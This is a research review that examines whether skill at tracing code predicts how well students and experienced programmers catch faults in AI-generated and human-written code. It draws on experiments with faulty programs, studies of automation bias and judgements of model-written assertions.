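| Start | cat, dog, ant | cat, dog, ant |
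| Reverse each word | tac, god, tna | tac, god, tna |
| Sort the list | god, tac, tna | god, tac, tna |
| Reverse each word again | – | dog, cat, ant |
| Return | **god, tac, tna** | **dog, cat, ant** |

Almost any input exposes this fault, unlike the fault in `largest`, which requires a reviewer to search for an awkward case. The faulty version returns the correct answer with each word spelled backwards, so its output is right only when every word is a palindrome, like "level" or "noon".

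Students can still miss it in several ways. Python's shorthand for reversing a word is `[::-1]`, and one student, who wrote of having "never seen two colons used like that before", could not get past the second row of the table. Another student might know the notation, recognise the plan after two steps and answer "god, tac, tna" without reading to the end.

A careful reader could also find the fault without tracing anything. A comment in the faulty version describes the last step as reversing the words again, which would restore the original words. Someone who notices this can reject the program without knowing how the list will be sorted, but might still predict the output incorrectly.

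### Automation bias or weak tracing?

Twenty-nine of the 32 students at least once gave the same output for the code as they had given for the description, when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues suspect that automation bias led students to assume the code worked and report what it was supposed to do, even though the researchers had reminded them that it might contain bugs. Only three students said they had made this assumption.

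If that account is right, too much trust could explain the mistake instead of weak tracing. A student who can trace perfectly but trusts the code too much to trace it would make the same mistake, and lessons in tracing would not help.

The scores are consistent with students often repeating their answers from the first part instead of reading the code. A student who always did this would pass about 59% of the tasks with correct code and almost none with faulty code. Since half the programs were correct, this student would pass about 30% overall, slightly below the 32.5% that students actually achieved. Students did better on correct code, by a margin far too large to be chance, but this need not reflect better tracing, because repeating the intended output earns full marks when the code is correct.

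Some students clearly read the code, because in 12 tasks they misjudged what the function should do but still predicted what the code returned, which they could rarely have done by copying their first answer. Giving the same answer to both questions is also not always a sign of trust. Students had to enter an output for every input, and those who could not read the code could sensibly guess the intended output, since half the programs worked. In that case, their apparent trust was a result of weak tracing. A few of the 29 may also have misunderstood the description and then given the same wrong answer for code that was correct.

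The figure of 29 students makes the mistake sound more common than it was, because each student made 15 predictions about code and was counted if they made the mistake even once. If every student had an independent 15% chance of making it on each prediction, about 91% of them would make it at least once, which matches the observed share. The real rate per prediction could be higher, since students probably repeated several answers within the same task. A count of wrong answers that matched the student's first answer would be more informative than a count of students, and Zi and colleagues have published the data needed to produce it.

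It is also unclear whether students make this mistake because the code is AI-generated. In the 2004 exam question about two sorted lists, many students made the same mistake with code that a person had written. Strictly, automation bias would mean that students trust a program more because a machine wrote it. To test that, researchers could show the same faulty program to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that a model wrote it and the other that a classmate did.

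Evidence from ordinary coursework is also inconclusive. Zi and colleagues cite Rahe and Maalej (2025), who saw beginners repeatedly submit AI-generated solutions without changing them. The students may have trusted the code, been unable to judge it, or wanted to finish the homework. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated the AI's output after each of 962 exchanges. They called it perfect 82.2% of the time and reported major errors 0.5% of the time. They were less confident in their ratings when they thought they had noticed minor flaws. These ratings show how often the students were satisfied, but counting false acceptances would require comparing each rating with an independent check of the output.

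Of the 61 students surveyed for *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), 24 trusted AI-generated code to work, 24 distrusted it and 13 were neutral. None chose "highly trust". The contrast with Zi's experiment is only suggestive because the participants were different, but general scepticism may not help students much when they judge a particular program that looks plausible. Inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation for false acceptance, since *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) documents it among experienced programmers too.

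One way to separate trust from ability is to remove the reasons for trust. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) encouraged business users to distrust the AI and gave them an incentive to do so. If students under those conditions still reported the intended output for faulty code, automation bias would be a poor explanation. Zi and colleagues only partly did this. They reminded students about bugs but gave every student the same $40 gift card regardless of performance.

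### Suspicion without a trace

Sixteen of the 32 students in Zi's experiment reported at least one occasion when they thought a program was wrong but could not predict its output. Ten of them could point to where the code departed from the description. The other six knew there was a bug but could not connect it to what the function was supposed to do.

A reviewer does not have to predict a program's output, and can recognize that `reverseWords` is wrong without being able to list the three words it returns. Under Zi's scoring, however, a student who spotted the extra reversal but then made a mistake in the sorting would fail. The 32.5% pass rate may therefore understate how well these students would have done if the researchers had only asked whether each program was correct.

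The size of the understatement is hard to judge, because students described their suspicions after the screen had shown them the right answers. It is easy to remember having doubted a program just after learning that it is faulty. Asking students for their verdict before showing them the answers would be a fairer measure.

Students can also suspect the wrong thing. In a task about alternating capital and small letters, one student saw that something did not fit and concluded that the example in the description was wrong. Another saw a function that calls itself, a standard technique called recursion, but thought it was an error and predicted that the program would crash on every input. Reviewers who distrust unfamiliar code will catch some faulty programs but also reject some good ones. Since models often write in a style that beginners do not know, beginners could often reject good code.

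Of the 32 students, 29 were in the credulous group and 16 in the suspicious group, so at least 13 were in both. A student might accept one program on trust and doubt the next, depending on whether anything in it looked odd. This makes it harder to predict how students review code from a stable trait, whether that trait is tracing skill or trust in machines.

### Repair after the tests have failed

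*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with far more students and a setup closer to everyday AI use. The 917 participants were taking a first programming course, taught in C, at the University of Auckland. For a graded lab, students described a small task in English, such as counting the negative numbers in a list. GPT-4o-mini wrote the code, and the platform ran it against hidden tests. The analysis covers 2,636 sessions, each consisting of one student's attempts at one task.

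Current models solve most beginner exercises, which gives students little reason to check the code, so the researchers arranged for it to be wrong. When the model's code failed the tests, the student saw it unchanged, along with the failures. When it passed, the platform asked the same model to insert a small, realistic fault, and gave the student the first altered version that ran but failed the tests. Some of these faults made a counter go up by two instead of one, started a loop one position beyond the end of a list, or returned the position after the right one. Students received working code in only about 7% of the model's replies, when the platform could not produce a suitable fault.

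Students handled the inserted faults well. The table shows what they did about the first program in a session, if it was faulty.

| | Inserted fault | Fault the model made itself |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Sent the model a new request first | 31% | 52% |
| Success when they edited | 92% | 63% |
| Median size of the edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

The overall success rates were 89.9% for inserted faults and 51.2% for the model's own, but these include students who sent a new request. The researchers counted a new request as a success if the model's next program would have passed without the new fault the platform inserted into it. That result reflects the request more than the student's reading of the code, so the rates for editing are the better measure of repair.

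Even these results do not show that inserted faults are easier for the same student. The platform inserted faults only when a student's request had already produced a working program, so those students had described the task well and needed to undo only one small change. The model's own faults often came from a poor description. In the researchers' sample of new requests after such a first failure, 31% corrected the function's signature (its inputs and the type of its result) and 28% extended the description of the task. Tracing the code would not reveal a missing requirement to a student who had not thought of it.

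The larger limitation is that students did not have to detect whether the code was faulty. The course warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the test results then showed them that the program had failed. About 93% of the replies that contained code were faulty, so a student who rejected every program without reading it would almost always have been right. The study therefore cannot measure how often students accept faulty code or reject correct code.

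The tests also helped students decide where to look, and sometimes a student could pass without finding the inserted fault. One task was to sort part of a list from smallest to largest. A common method compares the values at positions `i` and `j` and swaps them if the value at `i` is larger. In the correct code, `j` starts just after `i`. One inserted fault made `j` start at the beginning of the range instead. The table shows the effect on [3, 1, 2] if both loops run to the end of the range.

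| Version | `j` starts | Swap when the value at `i` is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Just after `i` | Larger | 1, 2, 3 |
| Inserted fault | At the beginning | Larger | 3, 2, 1 |
| Inserted fault, comparison flipped | At the beginning | Smaller | 1, 2, 3 |

The fault makes the code sort in the wrong direction. A student who saw that in the test results might guess that the comparison was reversed and flip it. This one-character change makes the program sort every list correctly, though in an unusual way, even though the line that the model altered is still there. The student would have fixed the code without tracing it or learning why it failed.

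Most students probably did more than guess. When they edited a program with an inserted fault, they typically ran it only once, which suggests that they did not rely on prolonged trial and error. In their written reflections, many said that the lab had given them practice in understanding and debugging code, and one described "executing it in my head". About half agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and nearly two-thirds said that they understood their own code better than the AI's. These results are consistent with students tracing code to repair it, but Pădurean and colleagues did not test how well the students traced.

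The selection of faults also made the task easier for students. The platform used only inserted faults that the hidden tests caught, but in ordinary work, human review matters most for the faults that tests miss. If the tests for `largest` had used only positive numbers, the platform would have treated the function as correct, inserted a second fault, and rewarded the student for removing it even though the original fault remained.

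### Success without seeing the code

If knowing how to program helps people work with AI because they can trace the code, the advantage should disappear when they can't see it. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) studied 100 university students in Zurich who could not see the code. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to a model and trying out the result, without reading the code.

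Each student worked on three small web applications. They explored a working sample, such as a meal planner, and then had to get the model Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce it or add a feature. The platform blurred the code as the model wrote it, so students could only use the application, notice what was wrong and ask for changes. A grader later scored how well each feature worked. Separate tests measured the students' computer science achievement, general reasoning and essay writing.

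Success correlated with achievement in computer science at 0.39 and with essay scores at 0.29. Together, the two accounted for about 21% of the variation in success. Adjusting for general reasoning lowered the correlations to 0.28 for achievement and 0.19 for essay scores, and the correlation with essay scores could then have been due to chance.

The correlation of 0.39 can't come from students tracing the model's code or spotting faults in it, because they couldn't see the code. It must reflect something broader, and Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest skill at breaking a problem into parts or a better vocabulary for describing what a program should do. Those skills would also help a code reviewer. So if a future study finds that good tracers are good reviewers of AI-generated code, a correlation of this size won't be enough to show that tracing helps, because a similar one appears where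 tracing is impossible. The experiment doesn't rule out an additional benefit from tracing when people can see the code, and Thorgeirsson and colleagues expect programming knowledge to matter more in that case.

The adjustment for general reasoning probably removed too little of its effect, because the reasoning test had only 16 questions and a reliability of 0.63. Applying the standard correction for that unreliability lowers the correlation between achievement and success from 0.28 to about 0.20, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 100 students.

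The achievement test had 12 questions, four each on definitions, tracing and completing code, but Thorgeirsson and colleagues report only the total score. A separate tracing score would also have been unreliable. The full test had a reliability of 0.73, and the usual formula for estimating the reliability of a shorter test gives about 0.48 for four questions of the same quality.

### The combination that is missing

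A search found no study that gave the same students tasks in tracing code, writing code and reviewing AI-generated code. Each of the three experiments lacks at least two of the measures needed to test whether a student's gap between writing and tracing predicts how well that student reviews AI-generated code.

| Experiment | Tracing | Writing code without AI | Review of AI-generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
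| Zi and colleagues | Measured on AI-generated code | Missing | No verdict on whether the code was correct |
| Pădurean and colleagues | Missing | Missing | Repair only, after failed tests |
| Thorgeirsson and colleagues | Four questions, with no separate score | Missing, apart from questions on completing code | Missing, because the code was hidden |

Zi's design would need the fewest changes. Students could first write a short program without help. Then, after reading each piece of AI-generated code, they could say whether it met the description before predicting any outputs or seeing the answers. The experiment would also have to be larger. Thorgeirsson and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 students for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. With 32 students, the chance would be about 40%.

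## Expert and novice reviewers compared on human-written code

Experienced programmers recognise familiar patterns in code, assume the details follow the pattern, and trace values by hand mainly when something looks odd. This saves effort and usually works on ordinary code, but it can make experts miss a fault in code that looks ordinary. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in the 1980s with short programs, and few asked participants to accept or reject code. In later experiments on finding faults, experience helped less reliably than one might expect.

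### How much a person can remember while tracing

Someone following a recipe can look at the kitchen counter to see what is ready. Someone tracing a program has to remember its state or write it down. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, illustrate the difficulty with a short program much like this one:

```python
def g(a, b, k):
    return a + b - k

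k = 2 + 5
m = 9 - k
print(g(m, k, g(4, 1, m)))
```

The program prints 6. To work that out, a reader has to pause one calculation of `g` to do another, and remember that `k` is 7 in the main program, 2 in the first calculation of `g` and 3 in the second. This takes up working memory, the short-term store in which people hold and manipulate information.

Crichton and colleagues first measured memory without any calculation. Fifteen people saw ten pairs such as `x = 4` for two seconds each, then tried to recall each name's value. They remembered an average of 6.5 values with single-letter names and 7.2 with common nouns, a difference that could be due to chance. People varied widely, with five of the fifteen averaging at least nine in both versions.

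A second experiment added arithmetic. Each line defined a new variable from earlier ones, as in `t = x - 1`, and disappeared once the person answered. Fourteen people each tried ten 11-line programs, and 101 of the 140 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The average attempt lasted until about line 8, which the researchers took to mean that people could hold about six values in memory.

Of the 101 wrong answers, 53 were numbers the person could have reached by confusing two variables, and the researchers classed the other 48 as calculation errors. Confusions typically happened around line 7 and calculation errors around line 3 or 4. The count of confusions may be too high, because by line 8 a person has seven earlier values to mix up, so an arithmetic slip will often match a possible confusion by chance.

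People also trace code in different orders. In a third experiment, 12 people read seven-line programs in which each line stayed blurred until they pointed at it. In 45% of attempts they started at the top, as a computer would. In the other 55% they started at the last line and worked backwards, finding values as they needed them. Working backwards led to an average of 1.37 more return visits per line. Crichton and colleagues treat these visits as signs of forgetting, though some are unavoidable, since a reader who leaves a sum to look up its parts has to come back to finish it. When the researchers put each calculation in its own function, the two approaches led to about the same number of return visits.

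These experiments show what tracing demands when people cannot use pen and paper and the programs have no loops, no variables that change value and no recognisable purpose. Participants needed basic Python skills, but the researchers did not compare experts with novices. Readers of the function `largest` have to remember only `n` and `best`, so a memory limit is unlikely to be why they miss its fault. Memory should matter more when a fault depends on values set in distant parts of a program.

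### Remembering patterns instead of lines

Experts can remember more code than novices without an unusually large memory if each thing they remember covers several lines. *Knowledge Restructuring and the Development of Expertise in Computer Programming* (Davies, 1992) describes the experiments behind this idea, which researchers borrowed from studies of chess players. In 1976, Shneiderman found that experts recalled more lines of a program than novices when the lines were in order, but not when they were shuffled. In 1986, Barfield found that experts still did well when he shuffled groups of related lines but kept each group together. When he shuffled every line, they did no better than intermediate programmers.

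Adelson (1981), in *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, looked at what the groups consist of. Five novices and five experts saw 16 lines of code in random order and tried to recall them. They did this nine times. Nobody told them the lines came from three short programs. The experts reconstructed the programs and recalled each one's lines in the order a computer would run them. The novices grouped lines by the type of instruction, putting all the conditions together, for example.

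Experts form beliefs about code before they read it because they know what usually comes next. In an experiment reported in *Expert Programming Knowledge*, Détienne (1990) showed experienced programmers a program one instruction at a time and asked what they expected from the rest. When they saw a variable called `I` start at 1, they inferred that it was a counter and that a later line would add 1 to it.

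These beliefs can lead experts to misremember code they have just read. When Détienne asked experts to recall programs they had just checked for errors, one remembered the kind of loop that most readers had expected instead of the kind in the program. Another recalled a separate section for creating records in a stock-management program. Such programs usually have that section, but this one did not. A reviewer who made the same mistake could approve a program in the belief that it handles a case it doesn't.

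### The cost of expecting ordinary code

Soloway and Ehrlich tested how much experts depend on convention. The clearest example is a small experiment in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)*, in which Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983) gave people a program with one line missing and asked them to fill it in. The program reads numbers until it reaches 99999, which marks the end of the input, then averages the others. The missing line sets the starting value of `Count`, which records how many numbers the program has read.

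In the conventional version, the program checks for the end marker, 99999, and leaves it out of the total, so `Count` should start at 0. In the unconventional version, the program adds 99999 to the total, so it starts the total at -99999 to compensate. `Count` must start at -1 because it also includes the end marker. The table traces the unconventional version on the input 10, 20, 99999.

| Step | Total | `Count` if it starts at -1 | `Count` if it starts at 0 |
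|---|---|---|---|
| Start | -99999 | -1 | 0 |
| Read 10 | -99989 | 0 | 1 |
| Read 20 | -99969 | 1 | 2 |
| Read 99999 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | – | **30 ÷ 2 = 15, correct** | **30 ÷ 3 = 10, should be 15** |

Of the 47 people who saw the conventional version, 37 (79%) filled in the right line, compared with only 3 of the 44 (7%) who saw the other version. Those three took four minutes on average. The 41 who got it wrong took about two and a half minutes, only slightly longer than people took to complete the conventional version correctly. Most people apparently did not notice that the program needed more thought, or did not want to spend the time.

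The participants were not experts by professional standards, since Soloway and colleagues counted anyone who had finished at least a second semester of programming as advanced. Their study also had no novice group, but Soloway and Ehrlich's larger 1984 study did. According to Davies, the advanced programmers in that study completed 61% of the programs correctly, compared with 48% for novices. On unconventional programs, the advanced group did no better than the novices. If the study used equal numbers of conventional and unconventional programs, the advanced group must have been about 26 points ahead on the conventional ones to produce the overall 13-point difference.

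Détienne adds that experts often completed the unconventional programs with the line that would have been right in a conventional one. A reviewer who relied on convention in the same way when reading the averaging program would see `Count` start at 0, recognise the usual way to start a counter, and miss a fault that shows up with any input.

The result shows only that experts lost their advantage over novices on unusual code, not that they are bad at reading it. Few programmers would write anything as strange as the unconventional averaging program, and a reviewer might reject it for that reason alone. The participants also had to guess what each program was for. A reviewer who knows that a program should calculate an average can run it on 10 and 20 and see that its output, 10, is wrong.

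Misleading names are a more common problem. Davies reproduces a program by Soloway and Ehrlich that goes through ten letters and keeps the one that comes latest in the alphabet, but stores it in a variable called `LeastLetter`. Someone who trusts the name will think the program finds the earliest letter. The program follows the same pattern as `largest`, but it starts from "a", which is safe because no lower-case letter comes before it, whereas `largest` starts from 0, which is not the smallest number. A reviewer who recognises the pattern knows what the code is meant to do, but still has to check the starting value against the inputs the program will receive.

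Détienne observed experts making this kind of mistake in a 1984 debugging experiment. They had trouble finding some errors when they strongly expected a particular value at that point in the program and did not check that it was there. She thinks this is more likely when people read their own programs, because they have firmer expectations of what the code should contain.

### Where novices did better

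Adelson's second experiment tested whether experts pay less attention to detail. Her participants read eight programs and answered questions about what each one did or how it worked. She published a fuller version in 1984, and Davies reproduces one of its programs, which draws a rectangle 40 characters wide and 20 high with a border made of the letter B. The question "Is the field wider than it is long?" is about what the program does, while asking which border it fills in first is about how it works.

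Before each program, participants saw a flowchart that showed either what the program did or how it worked. When the flowchart and the question did not match, novices were faster than experts at answering how a program worked, and experts were faster at answering what it did. Adelson found the same pattern in the number of mistakes, including when participants saw no flowchart. The condition without a flowchart is the most relevant to review, because nobody had told the participants what to pay attention to.

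When the flowchart matched the question, both groups answered both kinds of question equally quickly. So the experts could follow the details when something directed them there, but normally didn't look at them as closely. This suggests that a prompt such as "check the starting values" might help expert reviewers more than practice in tracing would. Adelson did not test this, and her participants were answering questions about programs, not searching them for faults.

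Other evidence suggests that experts, like novices, sometimes focus on a program's mechanics rather than its purpose. Détienne (1996), in *What model(s) for program understanding?*, describes an experiment by Pennington in which expert programmers read a short program and then answered questions about it. At first they did better on the order in which instructions ran than on what the program was for, but this reversed after they had modified the program. Détienne points out that they had also spent longer with the code by then, so the extra time, rather than the task, could explain the change. What experts take in seems to depend on why they are reading or how long they have spent with the code.

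### When experts trace

Détienne and Soloway (1990), in *An empirically-derived control structure for the process of program understanding*, asked experts to think aloud while they filled in missing lines of code. As long as the code met their expectations, the experts reasoned about it in general terms, without using particular values. In Lister's account of how beginners develop, only students at the third stage can reason this way. When the experts had no expectations, or their expectations conflicted or were insufficient, they turned to programming conventions, their knowledge of the program's subject, or what a familiar pattern requires of its parts. They also traced the program with actual values.

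So tracing is one of several methods that experts fall back on, and they need a reason to start. When faulty code looks the way they expect, they have no reason to trace it. For example, an expert who expects a search for the largest number to start at 0 will see nothing wrong with `largest`, however well they could trace it if asked.

Experts sometimes trace code that looks normal. Détienne reports that they tended to work through averaging programs with actual values, whether or not the code was conventional. She and Soloway suggest that experience had taught the experts that loop counters interact with the rest of a program in unexpected ways. This is evidence that experts know which parts of a program are worth tracing, but weaker evidence that they know which inputs to try, because the experiment did not measure how well the values they picked exposed faults.

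Tracing selectively has a drawback in larger programs. In several studies that Détienne reviews, programmers who had to change a program read only the parts they thought were relevant. This is sensible for someone who knows what has to change, but a reviewer does not know where the fault is, or whether there is one, and so has less basis for deciding what to skip. Littman and colleagues (1986) found that some experienced programmers instead worked through how the parts of a program affect one another before changing anything. Détienne considers this the most effective approach because it stops people from changing one part without noticing its effect on another.

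### What eye movements show

Eye tracking shows what people read without relying on what they say. In *Eye Movements in Code Reading* (2015), Busjahn and colleagues compared 14 novices with 6 experts as they read prose and short Java programs. Novices read code less linearly than prose, and experts strayed further from reading line by line. According to Crichton and colleagues, the experts' gaze was closer to the order in which a computer runs a program than to the way people read a book.

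Replications have produced different results on how much of this is due to experience. Peachock and colleagues (2017) repeated the study with students reading C++ and did not find the difference between more and less experienced readers. Peitek, Siegmund and Apel (2020), in *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?*, then tested 12 novices and 19 intermediate programmers. Experience affected their reading order, but the layout of the code affected it more. People jump around more in a program whose functions call one another than in one that runs from top to bottom. Researchers could therefore mistake a difference between programs for a difference between readers unless both groups read the same code.

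Jumping around the code isn't by itself a sign of expertise. In the experiment with blurred lines, people who had only passed a short Python test read backwards from the last line in more than half of their attempts. Eye tracking also can't show whether a reader understood the line they were looking at. An expert may only glance at `best = 0` because they have already seen the problem or because they assume there isn't one. Eye movements are more useful when researchers also record whether each person found the fault. They can do this when they test whether reviewers look in different places when told that a model wrote the code.

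### Does tracing or experience predict who finds faults?

One small study comes close to testing whether a person's tracing score predicts how well they review. Allen and Bidjerano (2016), in *Tracking the Novice Programmer*, gave 145 students at an American college a short test of tracing, explaining and writing code, and of correcting faulty code. About 38% of the students answered each of the two correction questions correctly. The table shows how success on those questions correlated with success on one question for each of the other skills.

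| | Tracing | Explaining | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correction question | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Second correction question | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The tracing question was therefore no better than the others at predicting who could correct faulty code. Success on the rest of the tracing questions was almost unrelated to success at correcting code. Some of those questions were too easy to be informative, including one that 93% of the students got right.

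For the individual claim to hold, tracing must also predict review among people who write code equally well. Allen and Bidjerano do not report the correlation between tracing and writing, but they used a statistical model to divide the students into a stronger and a weaker group. The two groups' success rates imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the tracing and writing questions in the table. Adjusting for writing would then lower the correlations between tracing and correction from 0.20 to about 0.03 and from 0.27 to about 0.12. With 145 students, neither adjusted correlation is clearly different from zero.

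That is evidence against a strong link, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The calculation uses only one question per skill, marked right or wrong, and such rough measures push correlations towards zero. The estimate also assumes that the two groups explain all of the overlap between tracing and writing. Allen and Bidjerano concluded that correcting code is largely separate from the other skills. That may be too strong, because 55% of students in their stronger group answered the first correction question correctly, compared with 20% in the weaker group. A general difference in ability could explain this result.

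Experiments with professionals have mostly compared methods or levels of experience and left tracing out. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for faults in small programs by three methods:

- Code reading meant working out what each small part did, combining the parts into a description of the whole, and comparing that description with the specification.
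- Functional testing meant running the program on inputs chosen from the specification, especially at the limits of what it allowed.
- Structural testing meant running the program until every statement had been executed at least once.

The professionals found more faults, and found them faster, by reading than by functional or structural testing. Reading did not have this advantage among the students. In one group of students, it worked about as well as functional testing and both beat structural testing, and in the other group the three methods did not differ. This fits the idea that experienced people get more out of reading code. But the reading method was closer to explaining than to tracing, because people had to say what the code did in general rather than what it returned for a particular input.

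Readers found more faults in how parts of a program fitted together, while functional testers found more faults in conditions and loops. Readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found. A reviewer who knows how much they may have missed can ask for another check.

Not every experiment finds an advantage for reading. In *Comparing and combining software defect detection techniques*, Wood and colleagues (1997) repeated the comparison with 47 students and small C programs. The three methods were about equally effective overall, and the best one depended on the program and its faults. Since all the participants were students, this result is consistent with Basili and Selby's finding that only professionals did clearly better by reading. Participants found many more faults with a combination of methods than with any single one.

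For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report vulnerabilities.

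A study of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit of experience. With 30 people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.5 or higher. Years of experience are also a crude measure of what a reviewer knows. Someone can write web applications for ten years without learning how attackers exploit them, and a reviewer who doesn't know an input is dangerous has no reason to trace it.

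Working memory seems to help reviewers find some kinds of faults but not others. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum et al., 2019), 50 people, most of them professional developers, reviewed one small and two larger code changes to which the researchers had added faults. The researchers tested each person's working memory separately. People with more working memory were moderately better at finding faults that could be recognised only by combining information from different parts of the code. For other faults, working memory made almost no difference. Participants also found a larger share of the faults in the small change than in the larger ones.

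This is to be expected if the main difficulty is keeping track of distant pieces of a program. It may also explain why a tracing score might predict review performance in one study and not in another. Someone with a good memory will probably do well both at long traces and at finding faults spread across files, even if neither skill helps the other. That correlation should largely disappear for a short function like `largest`, where everything needed to find the fault is on one screen.

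### Applying this to AI-generated code

All of these experiments used code written by people, so applying their results to AI-generated code requires inference. In the experiment by Zi and colleagues, beginners struggled because the model wrote in the compact style professionals use. Experts should find such code easier to read, but this also gives them less reason to stop and trace it, so they may miss a mistake inside a familiar pattern. A careful novice who traces every line could occasionally find a fault that an expert misses, although most novices would trace too unreliably to do so often.

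Détienne expected people to overlook more errors in their own programs because they know what the code is supposed to contain. Asking a model for code may have a similar effect, since someone who has just described a function also has a firm idea of what should come back. If that expectation makes people miss errors, the person who wrote the request is badly placed to be the only reviewer, and a colleague who has not seen the request might catch more. The benefit might be small, because the colleague would still need to know the requirement to judge the code.

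Subject knowledge should help reviewers as much with AI-generated code as with any other code. A payroll specialist can see that a deduction is too large without knowing how the program calculated it, and may think of the case where an employee changes jobs mid-month. A tracing score would not measure either ability.

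## Experiments in which experienced programmers judge AI-generated code

Experienced programmers also accept much faulty AI-generated code, and they feel about as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. In the most informative experiment, a mostly professional group accepted half of the wrong checks written by a model. More experienced people did no better, although the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience. Labelling code as AI-generated can make reviewers look at it longer, but the researchers who tested labels did not count how many faults the reviewers found.

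### Judging a one-line check

Reviewing a whole program is slow, so some researchers want people to review a few assertions about it instead. A model writes the program and the assertions, a person confirms that the assertions are right, and the computer checks the program against them. This works only if people can tell a right assertion from a wrong one.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 people who could read Python judged AI-generated assertions. Two-thirds were professional developers, and most participants had programmed for one to ten years. Each person saw a series of short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and the researchers picked one correct and one wrong assertion for each of 26 functions. Participants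 could assume that the functions worked. They judged whether each assertion was correct and how completely it captured what the function does, and said how confident they were.

An assertion counted as correct if it never stopped the function when the function returned the right answer. An assertion that checks very little can therefore be correct, and accepting a wrong one leads to false alarms later rather than missed faults. The judgement is still close to the one a reviewer makes, because people had to decide whether a piece of logic holds for every valid input.

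| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct assertions | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Wrong assertions | 51.0% | 49.0% |

People judged the assertions slightly better than chance, getting about 61% right when guessing would give 50%. They leaned towards acceptance and approved about 62% of the assertions they saw. If they had been unable to tell right from wrong, they would have approved about 62% of the wrong assertions too, but they approved 51% and rejected 49%.

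How much such reviewers help depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 assertions are wrong and people accept and reject at the rates in the table. They would accept 67 correct assertions and 5 wrong ones, which lowers the share of wrong assertions from 10% to 7%. They would reject the other 28, 23 of which are correct. People might become even less suspicious if they saw wrong assertions this rarely.

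Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was correct or wrong and whether the person judged it well or badly. A team therefore could not use its reviewers' stated confidence to decide which approvals to recheck.

### A wrong assertion that nearly everyone accepted

The widest gap was for `common`, a function that returns the numbers two lists share, in order and without repeats. It compares every number in the first list with every number in the second and collects the matches in a set, which keeps only one copy of each. The wrong assertion below, with one variable name shortened, uses `l1` and `l2` for the two lists and `ret` for the function's result.

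```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1
                      if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

The assertion builds its own list of shared numbers from `l1` and stops the program if that list differs from the function's result. Kaufman and colleagues give a counterexample in which `l1` is [1, 1, 2], `l2` is [1, 4], and the function correctly returns [1]. The table traces the assertion with these inputs.

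| Number from `l1` | Is it in `l2`? | Does it occur once in the result? | The assertion's list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | [1] |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | [1, 1] |
| 2 | No | – | [1, 1] |

The assertion compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]` and stops a function that is working correctly. The condition `ret.count(v) == 1` appears to remove repeats, but it counts copies in the result, which never contains more than one copy of a value, so the repeats in `l1` are not removed.

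Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Tracing the wrong assertion on the examples in the function's description would not have revealed the error. One example includes a repeated number, but the repeat is in `l2`, where it doesn't cause a failure. The reviewer has to think of an unusual input in which a shared number occurs twice in `l1`, much like the all-negative list that exposes the error in `largest`.

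*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers. Respondents found most faults easy to identify but listed omitted edge cases and misunderstood requests among the hard ones.

Kaufman and colleagues published separate rates for five of the functions: the three with the largest difference between people's accuracy on the correct and the wrong assertion, and the two with the smallest. The pattern is easier to see when their figures are converted into acceptance rates.

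| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |

For the top three functions, people accepted the correct and the wrong assertion at almost the same rate, so they could not tell them apart. These are extreme cases chosen from 26, and only about 14 people judged each assertion. The 10% for `common` is probably one person out of ten.

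Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted errors because they lean towards accepting whatever a model produces, or because it is harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The `match_parens` results are evidence against trust in AI explaining everything, since people rejected both versions more than 80% of the time. They seem to have reacted to how each line looked. The higher score on correct assertions could also come from limited testing. Someone who accepts an assertion after trying a few ordinary inputs and seeing no problem will be right about every correct assertion, without trusting the model or understanding the logic. Comparing these results with judgements of human-written assertions would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

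The assertions came from models that are now several generations old, which may affect how convincing the errors looked. Nobody has repeated the experiment with errors from current models. The models' age does not affect how often people saw a wrong assertion, because the researchers fixed that at about half. It is equally uncertain whether the results apply to whole programs. Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse on longer code. But an assertion packs a lot of logic into one line, and many programmers seldom write them, so some people might find an ordinary loop easier to judge.

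### How people reached their verdicts

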